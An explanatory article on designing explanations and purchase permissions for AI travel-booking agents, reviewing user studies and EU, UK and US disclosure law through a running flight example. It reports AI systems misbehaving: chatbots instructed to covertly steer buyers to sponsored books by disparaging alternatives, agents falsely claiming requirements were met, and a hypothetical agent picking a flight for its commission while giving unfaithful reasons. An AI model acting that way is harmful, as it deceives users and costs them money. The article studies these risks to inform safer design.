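This small gain of two correct judgements came from the answers that were right, which nobody rejected with the new display. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

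Participants caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the study was so small that the margin of error includes no difference. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display than without it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, though the margin of error for that increase only just excludes zero.

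The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A travel display can avoid this by showing "lands 15:10, your limit is 18:00" with a link to the offer, so the user can check the landing time on the airline's page.

Participants in the third study could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so error rates could be higher there.

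### Reviewing the whole task

A diagram of the agent's work can help users check it. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns the log of a finished task into an editable diagram of its steps and the data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed tasks that contained a mistake in either the prompt or the agent's work. They understood the work better and detected more errors with the diagram than in a prompt-only condition.

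This is consistent with the flowchart's poor result, because the flowchart was compared with other summaries of the same work, while Trace2Flow was compared with much less information. So a diagram seems to be better than very little information, but nobody has shown that it is better than a list of assumptions.

People succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. Some mistakes were hard or impossible to find from the final output alone. For example, a ticket for B looks the same whether or not the agent skipped a cheaper website, so the user would also have to check the execution log.

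### Explaining B by comparison with A

A shorter explanation is easier to read, but it has to keep the reasons that matter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares two kinds of explanation for agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, from which software can compute explanations directly. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, while a contrastive one keeps only what separates that action from an alternative. In an example about an agent fetching coffee, the contrastive explanation had two reasons instead of six. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agent programs, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew beyond ten items.

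Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, preferred the full version in two others and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

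The fourth scenario, in which a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station, suggests why people sometimes wanted more. The contrastive explanation was that the drone did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". That leaves out the low battery, which is probably what a reader would most want to know. Winikoff gives a similar reason for the third scenario, where the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it, an alternative readers may not have considered.

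A travel agent could make the same mistake by comparing B with C when the user is wondering about A. Winikoff recommends letting the user name the alternative. Until the user names one, the runner-up is a reasonable guess, as long as the user can select any other flight for comparison.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. They also felt they understood the system better, but only in one of the six scenarios. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

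The robot and drone behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate. But the experiment doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation would help anyone notice a bad choice.

### A display for flight B

These results support a display that starts with the choice and its main alternative, states the agent's assumptions, and lets the user open the details. The table gives the display's text for the flight example and the evidence for each layer.

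| Layer | What the user reads | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "I chose B, at €190, because it is nonstop." | Some evidence on trust, where short one-sentence reasons did better than full explanations, but none on catching errors |
| Alternative | "A would save you €40, but you would change planes once and land at 16:30." | Some evidence on trust and understanding, none on catching errors |
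| Exclusions | "D costs €120 but lands at 20:30, after your 18:00 limit. C costs €40 more than B and offers nothing else you asked for." | Design judgement, though users asked to see paths the agent didn't take |
| Assumptions | "I assumed that a nonstop flight is worth €70 to you and that any landing time before 18:00 is equally good. I did not check other booking sites." | The best supported layer, but only by small studies |
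| History | "You took this airline on 8 of your last 10 trips. That counted in B's favour, but B would have won without it. Ignore this history?" | Design judgement, though users asked to be able to change assumptions |
| Commission | "C pays this site a commission. None is reported for A, B or D." | Design judgement, based on how often agents left out sponsorship |
| Full record | "See every offer, score and source." | Some evidence that people catch errors by comparing sources |

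On a phone, the reason, the alternative and the assumptions should appear together, because the reason on its own would hide the cheaper flight. The exclusions and history can open with a tap, and the last layer shows the complete decision record. A commission on the chosen flight should always be visible, since a user who doesn't suspect one has no reason to look for it.

The assumptions should be prominent because often only the user can tell that they are wrong. No automatic check can establish whether this traveller would pay €70 to avoid changing planes. In the aquarium task, three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and they wanted three different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The right answer depended on which calculation the user wanted.

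The agent should list only assumptions that could change the result and separate them from missing information. If it couldn't find the baggage fee for B, the screen should show "baggage fee not found" rather than include an estimate in the fare. The software can do this reliably only if it saves whether the agent found or estimated each value.

The first screen should mention any flight cheaper than the chosen one that was removed by a hard constraint, because the constraint may be a mistake. Suppose the agent had wrongly treated a nonstop flight as a requirement. A would move to the exclusions with the note "has one stop, and you required nonstop". The user could spot the mistake at once, but only if they opened that layer. Under this rule, D in the example would also appear on the first screen, since it is €70 cheaper than B.

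A better fare on a site the agent never searched is harder to catch. The display can show that the agent didn't check other sites, but not what they offered. Participants in the third study worried about this too, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A traveller booking an expensive trip should still do a quick search of their own.

Nobody has tested this display as a whole. A developer could test it by giving travellers finished searches, some with a planted mistake, and counting how many mistakes they catch before they pay. Asking travellers to rate the display's clarity would be a poor substitute, because participants in the third study felt more confident without catching more errors.

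### When may an agent buy without asking?

The user most needs the display just before a purchase that can't be undone. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) argue in *Preference Is Not Permission* that a good match doesn't by itself give an agent permission to buy. The agent should therefore include this step even when it is sure that a flight suits the user.

The researchers asked 15 people, including two of the paper's authors, to play a shopper and say whether an agent could buy automatically, had to ask first or could not buy. The 270 cases covered clothes and hotel rooms. Each set of cases started with a suitable item that was returnable, normally priced and well documented, with no hurry to buy. The researchers then changed these conditions one at a time and in some combinations.

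Even when every condition favoured the purchase, people rejected automatic buying in 37 of the 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they wanted the agent to ask first. They allowed automatic purchase more often for hotels (50% of answers) than for clothes (25%). The study didn't include flights, so it's unclear how often people would allow it for them.

The researchers also gave the cases to 16 language models, with standing instructions that ranged from buying only if certain to just buying the best match. All the models respected an explicit price limit, going ahead in only 0.4% of cases when an item exceeded it by 20%. They were much less reliable about purchases that couldn't be undone. For non-refundable hotel rooms, they held back in 81% of cases under cautious instructions but only 10% under permissive ones.

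A user who tells an agent "just book the best flight" would therefore probably still be protected by the €250 limit but lose most of the protection against a mistaken booking that can't be refunded. Ordinary code can provide that protection by blocking any non-refundable purchase until the user approves it.

Missing information is another reason to ask. In 60% of the purchases that models made on weak evidence, the model had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. Shimizu and colleagues added a second model that checked whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. It stopped all of these purchases. Under the most permissive instruction, it led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agent always asked. But the test cases stated clearly what was missing, and real websites often don't. The check also ignored refunds, so a well-documented, non-refundable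 ticket would pass.

The agent might be able to learn when a particular person wants to be asked. The 15 people disagreed a lot, but their answers followed personal patterns. After 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%. That would be wrong about one time in five, and few travellers would answer 40 questions first. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, the patterns also didn't carry over between clothes and hotels. Accuracy fell from at least 83% within one category to about 32% across categories, roughly what guessing among three answers would give.

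For flights, the safest reading of this evidence is that the agent should ask before buying by default. It could buy without asking if the user has explicitly allowed this for that kind of trip, the ticket is refundable, and the agent has found all the information it needs to check the user's requirements. This rule is a design judgement, since the experiment tested neither flights nor real purchases.

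### Asking once, at the right moment

When an agent asks too often, people stop reading the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents that ask for permission to change files or run commands. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

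An agent that asks before every search or filter may therefore get a careless "yes" when it asks about spending money. But asking only at the end is also risky, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, also described by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way rather than only at the end. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study also liked the agent's clarifying questions, and two wanted them together in a single interruption.

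A practical rule is to ask the user a question during the search only if the answer could change the choice. B costs €40 more than A, but it is nonstop and on the familiar airline, which the agent counts as worth €30. B is therefore the better choice if a nonstop flight is worth more than €10 to the user. Suppose the agent estimates that value at €70 and could be wrong by €40 in either direction. The value is then at least €30, so B is better regardless and asking would waste the user's time. If the user has told the agent to ignore the airline history, B is better only if a nonstop flight is worth more than €40. The value could be as low as €30, so the agent should ask, "Would you pay €40 more to avoid changing planes?"

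The second interruption comes before payment. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. If B's fare is non-refundable, the approval screen could read "Buy B for €190? You cannot get this money back", above the reason, the alternative and the assumptions. If the fare is refundable, the screen should give the refund deadline and any fee.

The screen should also offer more choices than yes and no. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Salerno and colleagues want people to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. A traveller who declines B may prefer A, may want to avoid that airline altogether, or may have decided not to travel. If the agent learns only "no", it could offer another flight on the same airline. The agent also shouldn't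 treat several approvals in a row as permission to buy the next ticket without asking, since they may reflect only habit or haste.

After the purchase, the user can still check the record, but if the ticket is non-refundable, it may be too late to do more than complain or prevent the same mistake next time. Even so, in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of those asked about permissions wanted persistent information or audit logs. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes skipped or shortened their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These findings support keeping the full record available without making anyone read it, but the respondents were software practitioners supervising work tools, and travellers may want less detail.

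A saved record can also make the next booking easier. In the Trace2Flow study, people who adapted a finished workflow to a related task did about as well and took about as long as people who adapted their old prompt. People tended to prefer the workflow when they needed only small changes. A traveller repeating the trip next month could open the record for B, change the landing limit to 20:00, remove the airline history and have the agent search again.

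## Do explanations make people trust an agent and accept its choices?

A clear explanation of flight B may convince a user to buy it, but an equally clear explanation of flight C may convince them to buy C instead. The number of people an explanation convinces therefore doesn't show whether it helps them. Researchers use separate terms for convincing users and helping them.

*Trust in Automation*, by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the agent pay for B. It is appropriate if the user follows the agent when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Acceptance means going along with one choice.

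Trust and reliance often go together but are not interchangeable, as *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) points out. People who say they trust a system may still decide for themselves, for instance because they will be held responsible for the result.

A little arithmetic shows why more trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose an agent picks the right flight with probability p, and a user who rejects its pick finds the right flight with probability u. The user accepts a share a of the picks but can't tell good ones from bad ones. The chance of ending up with the right flight is then

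u + a(p − u)

Accepting more of the agent's picks helps only if the agent chooses better than the user. In the table, a user who searches alone finds the right flight 60% of the time.

| Effect of the explanation | Right flight, if the agent is right 80% of the time | Right flight, if the agent is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the user accepts 70% of picks | 74% | 46% |
| Persuades, so the user accepts 90% of picks | 78% | 42% |
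| Informs, so the user accepts 90% of right picks and 30% of wrong ones | 85% | 64% |

The informative explanation gives the best results in both columns. But with the better agent, users accept only 78% of picks when given the informative explanation and 90% when given the persuasive one. A company that chose explanations by acceptance rate would therefore choose the persuasive one, despite its worse results.

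### What experiments found before agents

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, 2000) reports a study in which the researchers showed users of a film site 21 kinds of explanation and asked how likely they would be to see each film. According to the summary in *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), simple displays, such as a chart of other viewers' ratings or a figure for the site's past accuracy, were more persuasive than abstract ones. A figure for past accuracy gives users a reason to rely on the site but doesn't explain why it chose a particular film.

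More information can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course. Other students graded their essays, and an algorithm corrected for biased graders. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read an explanation of the correction. When they also saw the raw grades and the calculation, the benefit disappeared. Likewise, a traveller may need no explanation when the agent picks the cheapest flight, but probably needs one when it picks a flight they didn't expect.

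Even an empty explanation may win trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested a nutrition app on 30 people. Some received a real explanation, some received one with no information, and some received none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

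These studies measured what people thought of a system, while *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) measured whether people got the right answer. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Like the persuasive explanation in the table, the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong.

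In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy or when using the explanation was as much work as solving the maze. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by checking.

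On this account, "B costs €40 more than A" is a useful explanation because the user can check it in seconds. "I compared 300 fares and B suits you best" isn't useful, because the user would have to repeat the search to check it.

Control can matter as well. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They also forecast better as a result because the model was more accurate than they were, but relying on a model less accurate than they were would have made their forecasts worse.

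### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any recommendation. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) tested whether fluency is enough to convince people. In the study, 759 people in the United States rated film recommendations on scales from 1 to 7. Some saw no explanation, some saw a generic one about the film, and others saw one that connected the film to others they had watched. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations.

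| Explanation | Understanding and trust | Willingness to watch the film |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 4.61 |
| Generic | 4.97 | 4.36 |
| Linked to viewing history | 5.38 | 4.85 |

The generic explanations did not improve understanding and trust, and people were less willing to watch the film with them than with no explanation. This drop was significant in a direct comparison, but not in an analysis that accounted for people giving several ratings each. Explanations linked to the viewing history scored higher on both measures, but by less than half a point.

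The history recorded which films people had watched but not whether they had liked them. Feng and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat such a history as evidence of taste. A travel agent would make the same mistake if it cited a user's loyalty to an airline that their employer chose.

Manderlier and colleagues tested a true explanation against a false one. They built a film recommender that describes five types of viewer and predicts a user's rating of a film as a weighted average:

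predicted rating = h₁w₁ + … + h₅w₅

Here w₁ is the rating that the first type of viewer would give the film, h₁ is how closely the user matches that type, and so on. The recommender doesn't compare a new film directly with films the user has liked, so "you liked *Interstellar*" doesn't describe how it arrived at a recommendation.

A language model wrote the explanations, and 326 students and staff at a Belgian university took part. One group received no explanation. The other groups received explanations based on the viewer types, on films they had liked, or on both.

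People rated the history-based explanations as slightly more transparent than the ones based on viewer types, although only the viewer-type explanations reflected how the recommender worked. They found the combined explanations less satisfying than either of the others. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people liked the recommended films.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the true explanations. Their prompt ruled out any mention of viewer types or their weights, so they tended to be vague, and some participants complained that they could apply to any film. People may therefore have preferred the false explanations because they were more specific. For flight B, "nonstop" is both specific and true. But a company that selected explanations by user ratings might still put "the airline you usually fly" first, even though B would have won without it.

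### Letting people correct the agent

He and colleagues examined whether people judge an agent better when they take part in its work. They recruited 248 people online and gave each six everyday tasks, including booking a return flight between London and Amsterdam. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. It wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

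The participants were split almost evenly into four groups. In the first, the agent did everything automatically. People in the second could edit the plan, those in the third could approve or correct each action, and those in the fourth could do both. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct result.

The trust figures in the table combine the two groups that couldn't edit the plan. They are calculated from the reported shares of people who trusted sound plans and distrusted flawed ones.

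| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, fully automatic | Correct result, user could edit and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book a flight | Sound | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

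On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, in 87% of cases. The flawed plans were for the tasks a pilot group had rated as riskiest, so people had two reasons to be careful. He and colleagues suspect the plans were convincing because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

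Letting people edit the plan didn't make their trust more accurate. Editing helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and so carried out only one. But people also edited correct plans and made some of them worse. The alarm task succeeded in 95% of cases when the agent worked alone, and in 75% to 82% when people could change the plan.

Correcting individual actions was more useful, particularly for the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 6% or less to over 20% when people could correct its actions. For the flight, the agent alone did slightly better than any group with human help, but the difference wasn't significant. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, and those differences weren't significant either.

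People who took part in the work also found it more demanding and were less confident. The group that left everything to the agent was the most confident, although 46% of its results were wrong. At the end, all groups rated their general trust in the agent about the same.

The trust measure is flawed because it judges trust by whether the plan was sound, not by whether it worked. He and colleagues counted people as correct if they trusted the sound plan for Japan, which the agent almost always failed to carry out, and as wrong if they trusted the credit-card plan, which worked 78% of the time. A second measure, based on whether people trusted the actual result, avoids this problem. About 65% of those judgements were correct in every group, so taking part didn't help there either.

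These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants could choose whether to use the model. More of them chose to use it when they could adjust it. Participants in the agent study couldn't choose whether to use the agent, so that study shows whether control improved their judgement but not whether it would have made them more willing to use the agent. A newer agent would make fewer mistakes, but people might then check it less.

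### Do people notice when an agent steers them?

An agent can also use explanations to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of more than 5,000. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored", so random choices would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

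| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

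The chatbot with neutral descriptions did about as well as the search page, so conversation alone made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models.

The detection score is the share of people who noticed that the shop was promoting something, multiplied by the share of the books they named that were sponsored. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% in the table. The score was low mainly because few people noticed the persuasion.

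The labels and warning didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. But the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 percentage points, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The group with labels also took part a few weeks after the group without them. The labeled group's detection score of 35.1% is hard to interpret, because people who saw a label might not have called open advertising "bias".

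Salvi and colleagues compared how the models described sponsored and other books. The models almost always praised sponsored books, but the techniques most closely linked to a sale were adding doubts and caveats about the other books or giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. The link may not be causal, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. An agent promoting flight C could similarly describe its early arrival at length and mention B only as "another option, though it lands later". Displaying the price, stops and landing time of each flight would make this harder, but the experiment didn't test such a display.

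After choosing, participants could exchange the book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But most people may never have cared much about their choice, since about two thirds in every group took the dollar. Someone who needs to land by 18:00 and has €250 to spend may be harder to steer, though the sponsored-flight experiments suggest that models would try if a site instructed them to.

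People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them. So a travel company can't conclude that its agent serves customers well just because they are satisfied.

### When transparency goes with less delegation

Roy, Nazari Tehrani and Rasoolimanesh surveyed 421 Australian travellers about handing travel decisions to generative AI, from drafting plans to making the final choice. Travellers were more willing to delegate if they thought the AI was reliable and believed its provider could be held accountable. But those who saw it as more transparent were less willing to delegate at every level.

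Roy and colleagues call this the "transparency paradox". They suggest that people use AI to avoid the work of searching and comparing, so a long account of how it weighed every flight makes them do some of that work anyway.

This explanation is plausible and fits Kizilcec's result, but a survey can't establish it. Travellers who are reluctant to delegate may look more closely at how a system works and therefore perceive more transparency. Cautious people may also be both more reluctant to delegate and more likely to perceive transparency, without either causing the other. The survey also didn't compare short and long explanations, so it can't show that length was the problem.

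The statistics could produce a negative result too. Surveys of this kind often estimate the effects of all the characteristics together, which shows how transparency relates to delegation among people who consider the AI equally reliable. With just two characteristics, the standardised effect of transparency is

β = (r(T,D) − r(R,D)·r(T,R))/(1 − r(T,R)²)

where T is transparency, R is reliability, D is willingness to delegate, and each r is the correlation between two of them. Suppose transparency has a correlation of 0.3 with delegation and 0.7 with reliability, and reliability has a correlation of 0.6 with delegation. Then β is (0.3 − 0.42)/0.51, or about −0.24. In this invented case, people who see more transparency are more willing to delegate overall, but the estimated effect is negative because reliability accounts for more than all of the link.

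Press accounts of the survey differ. In ETV Bharat's *Should AI Agents Build Our Travel Itineraries?* (2026), Roy makes the causal claim that "excessive transparency reduces our willingness to delegate". An article on the Greek lifestyle site Thats Life, *Πριν εμπιστευτείς τις διακοπές σου στην AI, δες τι λέει νέα μελέτη!*, which places the study in the journal *Tourism Management Perspectives*, describes a negative link between willingness to delegate and how much importance travellers attached to transparency. That would be a different finding, because people who want more information might hesitate to hand over a decision. The article also says that the study found an association and did not prove that transparency reduces trust.

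Troise and Bresciani (2026) give the opposite advice in *Responsible AI for trustworthy tourism*, recommending that travel platforms add transparency and user control to increase trust. Researchers could test this by offering travellers the same flight with either a short or a long explanation, assigned at random, and counting how many let the agent book it. Some of the flights should be bad choices, so that the experiment also shows whether travellers were right to accept.

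### How many travellers would let AI book?

Survey results vary widely, partly because the questions differ. The Tribune's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* reports on a survey by the research company Skift and the consultancy McKinsey. In it, 71% of travellers were comfortable letting AI suggest ideas and 67% letting it narrow and compare options. About half would let it book a flight or hotel, though 74% preferred to complete bookings themselves.

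The last two figures can both be right, because someone may be comfortable with an AI booking for them and still prefer to do it themselves. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% must have held both views.

The figure was much lower in a Booking.com survey, where only 7% of Australians were comfortable with AI making decisions independently, according to the Australian site Travel Weekly. But "book this hotel for me" can mean a hotel the user has already chosen, while "making decisions independently" leaves the user out. The Booking.com question also seems to cover AI in general, whereas Skift and McKinsey asked about particular steps of a trip.

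In the Skift and McKinsey survey, 16% of respondents had used an AI tool to complete a booking, while 43% had booked directly with an airline or hotel and 42% had used an online travel agency. Even 16% seems high given how few bookings companies have detected from agents. Some respondents may have counted bookings they started in a chatbot and finished on an ordinary website.

Both companies also sell or advise on travel, so they have an interest in how the industry adopts AI. Their figures may still be right, but they are a rough guide to attitudes rather than a forecast of how many customers would buy.

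Asked what would make them trust automated booking, 52% of travellers in the Skift and McKinsey survey wanted to review and change the details before confirming. Another 30% wanted "accurate recommendation records", which probably means a history of good recommendations rather than a saved record of each decision. A further 20% wanted a person to step in if something went wrong, and 14% said nothing would convince them. (People could evidently give more than one answer.)

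### Do short reasons, control and accountability matter more than detail?

Roy and colleagues propose to resolve their paradox by showing the essential information first and letting users ask for the rest, much like the layered display for flight B. This proposal and their findings on accountability and the wish to review bookings suggest that travellers mainly want a short reason, some control and someone who will fix mistakes, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

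Short reasons have the most experimental support, but their effect depends on what they contain. Students in Kizilcec's study lost trust when they received too much information, and Manderlier and colleagues found combined explanations less satisfying. But participants in Feng and colleagues' study rated explanations slightly higher when the text mentioned more films they had seen, up to a maximum of four. Generic explanations of similar length did no better than none. A reason should therefore be specific as well as short, such as "B is nonstop, but A would save you €40." It is less certain that a short reason also helps people reject a bad flight, though the maze experiments suggest that it can if it makes checking easy.

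Control seems to make people more willing to use a system. Dietvorst and colleagues showed this experimentally, and it matches what travellers say in surveys. Hospitality.today's *AI as travel inspiration, not final authority*, a summary of a paper in the *Journal of Travel Research*, reports that travellers are more satisfied when they refine recommendations themselves. But the agent study gives little reason to expect that control in general leads to better bookings. Control helped when people could see and correct a specific mistake, and did harm when they changed something that was already right. A user who changes the €70 value of a nonstop flight is correcting something they know more about than the agent does, which is probably not true of a user who rewrites the agent's search plan.

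The evidence on accountability is a correlation in one survey. Travellers who believe that a provider will answer for its mistakes may simply have a better opinion of AI companies. An experiment could offer everyone the same flight with the same explanation, and promise half of them compensation if the agent fails to follow their instructions. The promise would probably lead more people to accept the flight, and would give them a better reason to do so than a more persuasive explanation would. The agent would be no more accurate, but if it bought C instead of B and the company refunded the €40 difference, the mistake would cost the user less.

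## What does the law require to be recorded or disclosed?

To claim back the €40 difference between C and B, the user must first find out that the agent chose C for its commission. None of the laws discussed here requires a company to keep a decision record for an ordinary flight booking. A few give the user a right to a reason, and several require the company to disclose payments or favoured airlines. The table assumes that a booking site runs the agent.

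| Rule | Does it cover a flight booking? | Log | Reason | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Doubtful | Not expressly | Yes, for this result | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 86 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably | No | General ranking criteria | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Only on an online platform | No | General ranking criteria | No |
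| EU airline reservation code, Regulation 80/2009 | Mainly the systems behind the agent | No | No | No, but it bans biased ranking |
| Proposed EU replacement for that code | Yes, on larger booking sites | No | Ranking criteria | Yes |
| US airline display rule, 14 CFR Part 256 | Probably | No | No | Only that some airlines get preference |
| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Probably | No | No | If silence would mislead |
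| UK consumer law | Yes | No | Ranking criteria | Yes |

### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main question in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was what this information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

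The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not easily understand either. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

This in effect makes a faithful explanation a legal requirement. "Nonstop and lands earliest" would fail because the early arrival played no part in the choice of C. The ruling doesn't mention logs, but a company that saved nothing would struggle to explain a month later what its agent had actually applied.

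In this example, the agent could follow the Court's suggestion about different data without disclosing the commission, which isn't personal data. It could truthfully say, "Without your booking history, I would still have chosen C" and "With a limit of €200, I would have chosen B." But the Court also described the "logic" as covering the use of personal data and other data, so a user could argue that the explanation must include the commission, though that argument is untested.

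Under the ruling, a booking site that claims its ranking formula is a trade secret would have to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much the user may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rules probably don't apply to flight C. The traveller still gets a usable flight, though for €40 too much, whereas the Austrian customer was refused a contract altogether. The small sum alone doesn't settle the question, because that contract cost only €10 a month. The decision is also less clearly automated, because the traveller approves it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly"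 on it. That ruling concerned a company that relied on a score to decide about someone else, whereas the traveller relies on a recommendation to make their own decision. The rules would be more likely to apply if an agent bought a non-refundable ticket without asking.

Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, the user can ask for their personal data under the rest of Article 15. The Court of Justice also treats data that a company generates about someone as personal data, so the request should cover an inferred preference such as "prefers airline X". The user could then find out that the agent had mistaken their employer's choices for their own, but not how much the mistake affected which flight or hotel it chose.

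### Logging under the AI Act

The most direct logging duty is in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made with certain high-risk systems significantly affects them.

EU lawmakers postponed much of this in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. Under the amended *Article 113* of the AI Act, the sections that include the logging duty apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

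Even after the delay, the Act won't require a log or an explanation of flight C in 2028, because booking a holiday flight isn't one of the Annex III fields. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of those fields.

One part of the Act, Article 50, does apply to a booking agent. It requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. A company can comply by labelling its agent as AI, without disclosing why the agent chose C.

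### Ranking and paid placement in the EU

European consumer law is more useful for detecting the commission. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that let consumers search the offers of several sellers to disclose the main ranking criteria and their relative importance. It also bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment made specifically for a higher position.

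If the commission puts C ahead of B, as it does in this example, the airline is paying for position, even if it pays the same commission wherever its flights appear. It's less certain that one recommended flight in a conversation counts as a "search result". A company would be taking a risk if it assumed otherwise, because a single recommendation gives C more prominence than any list could.

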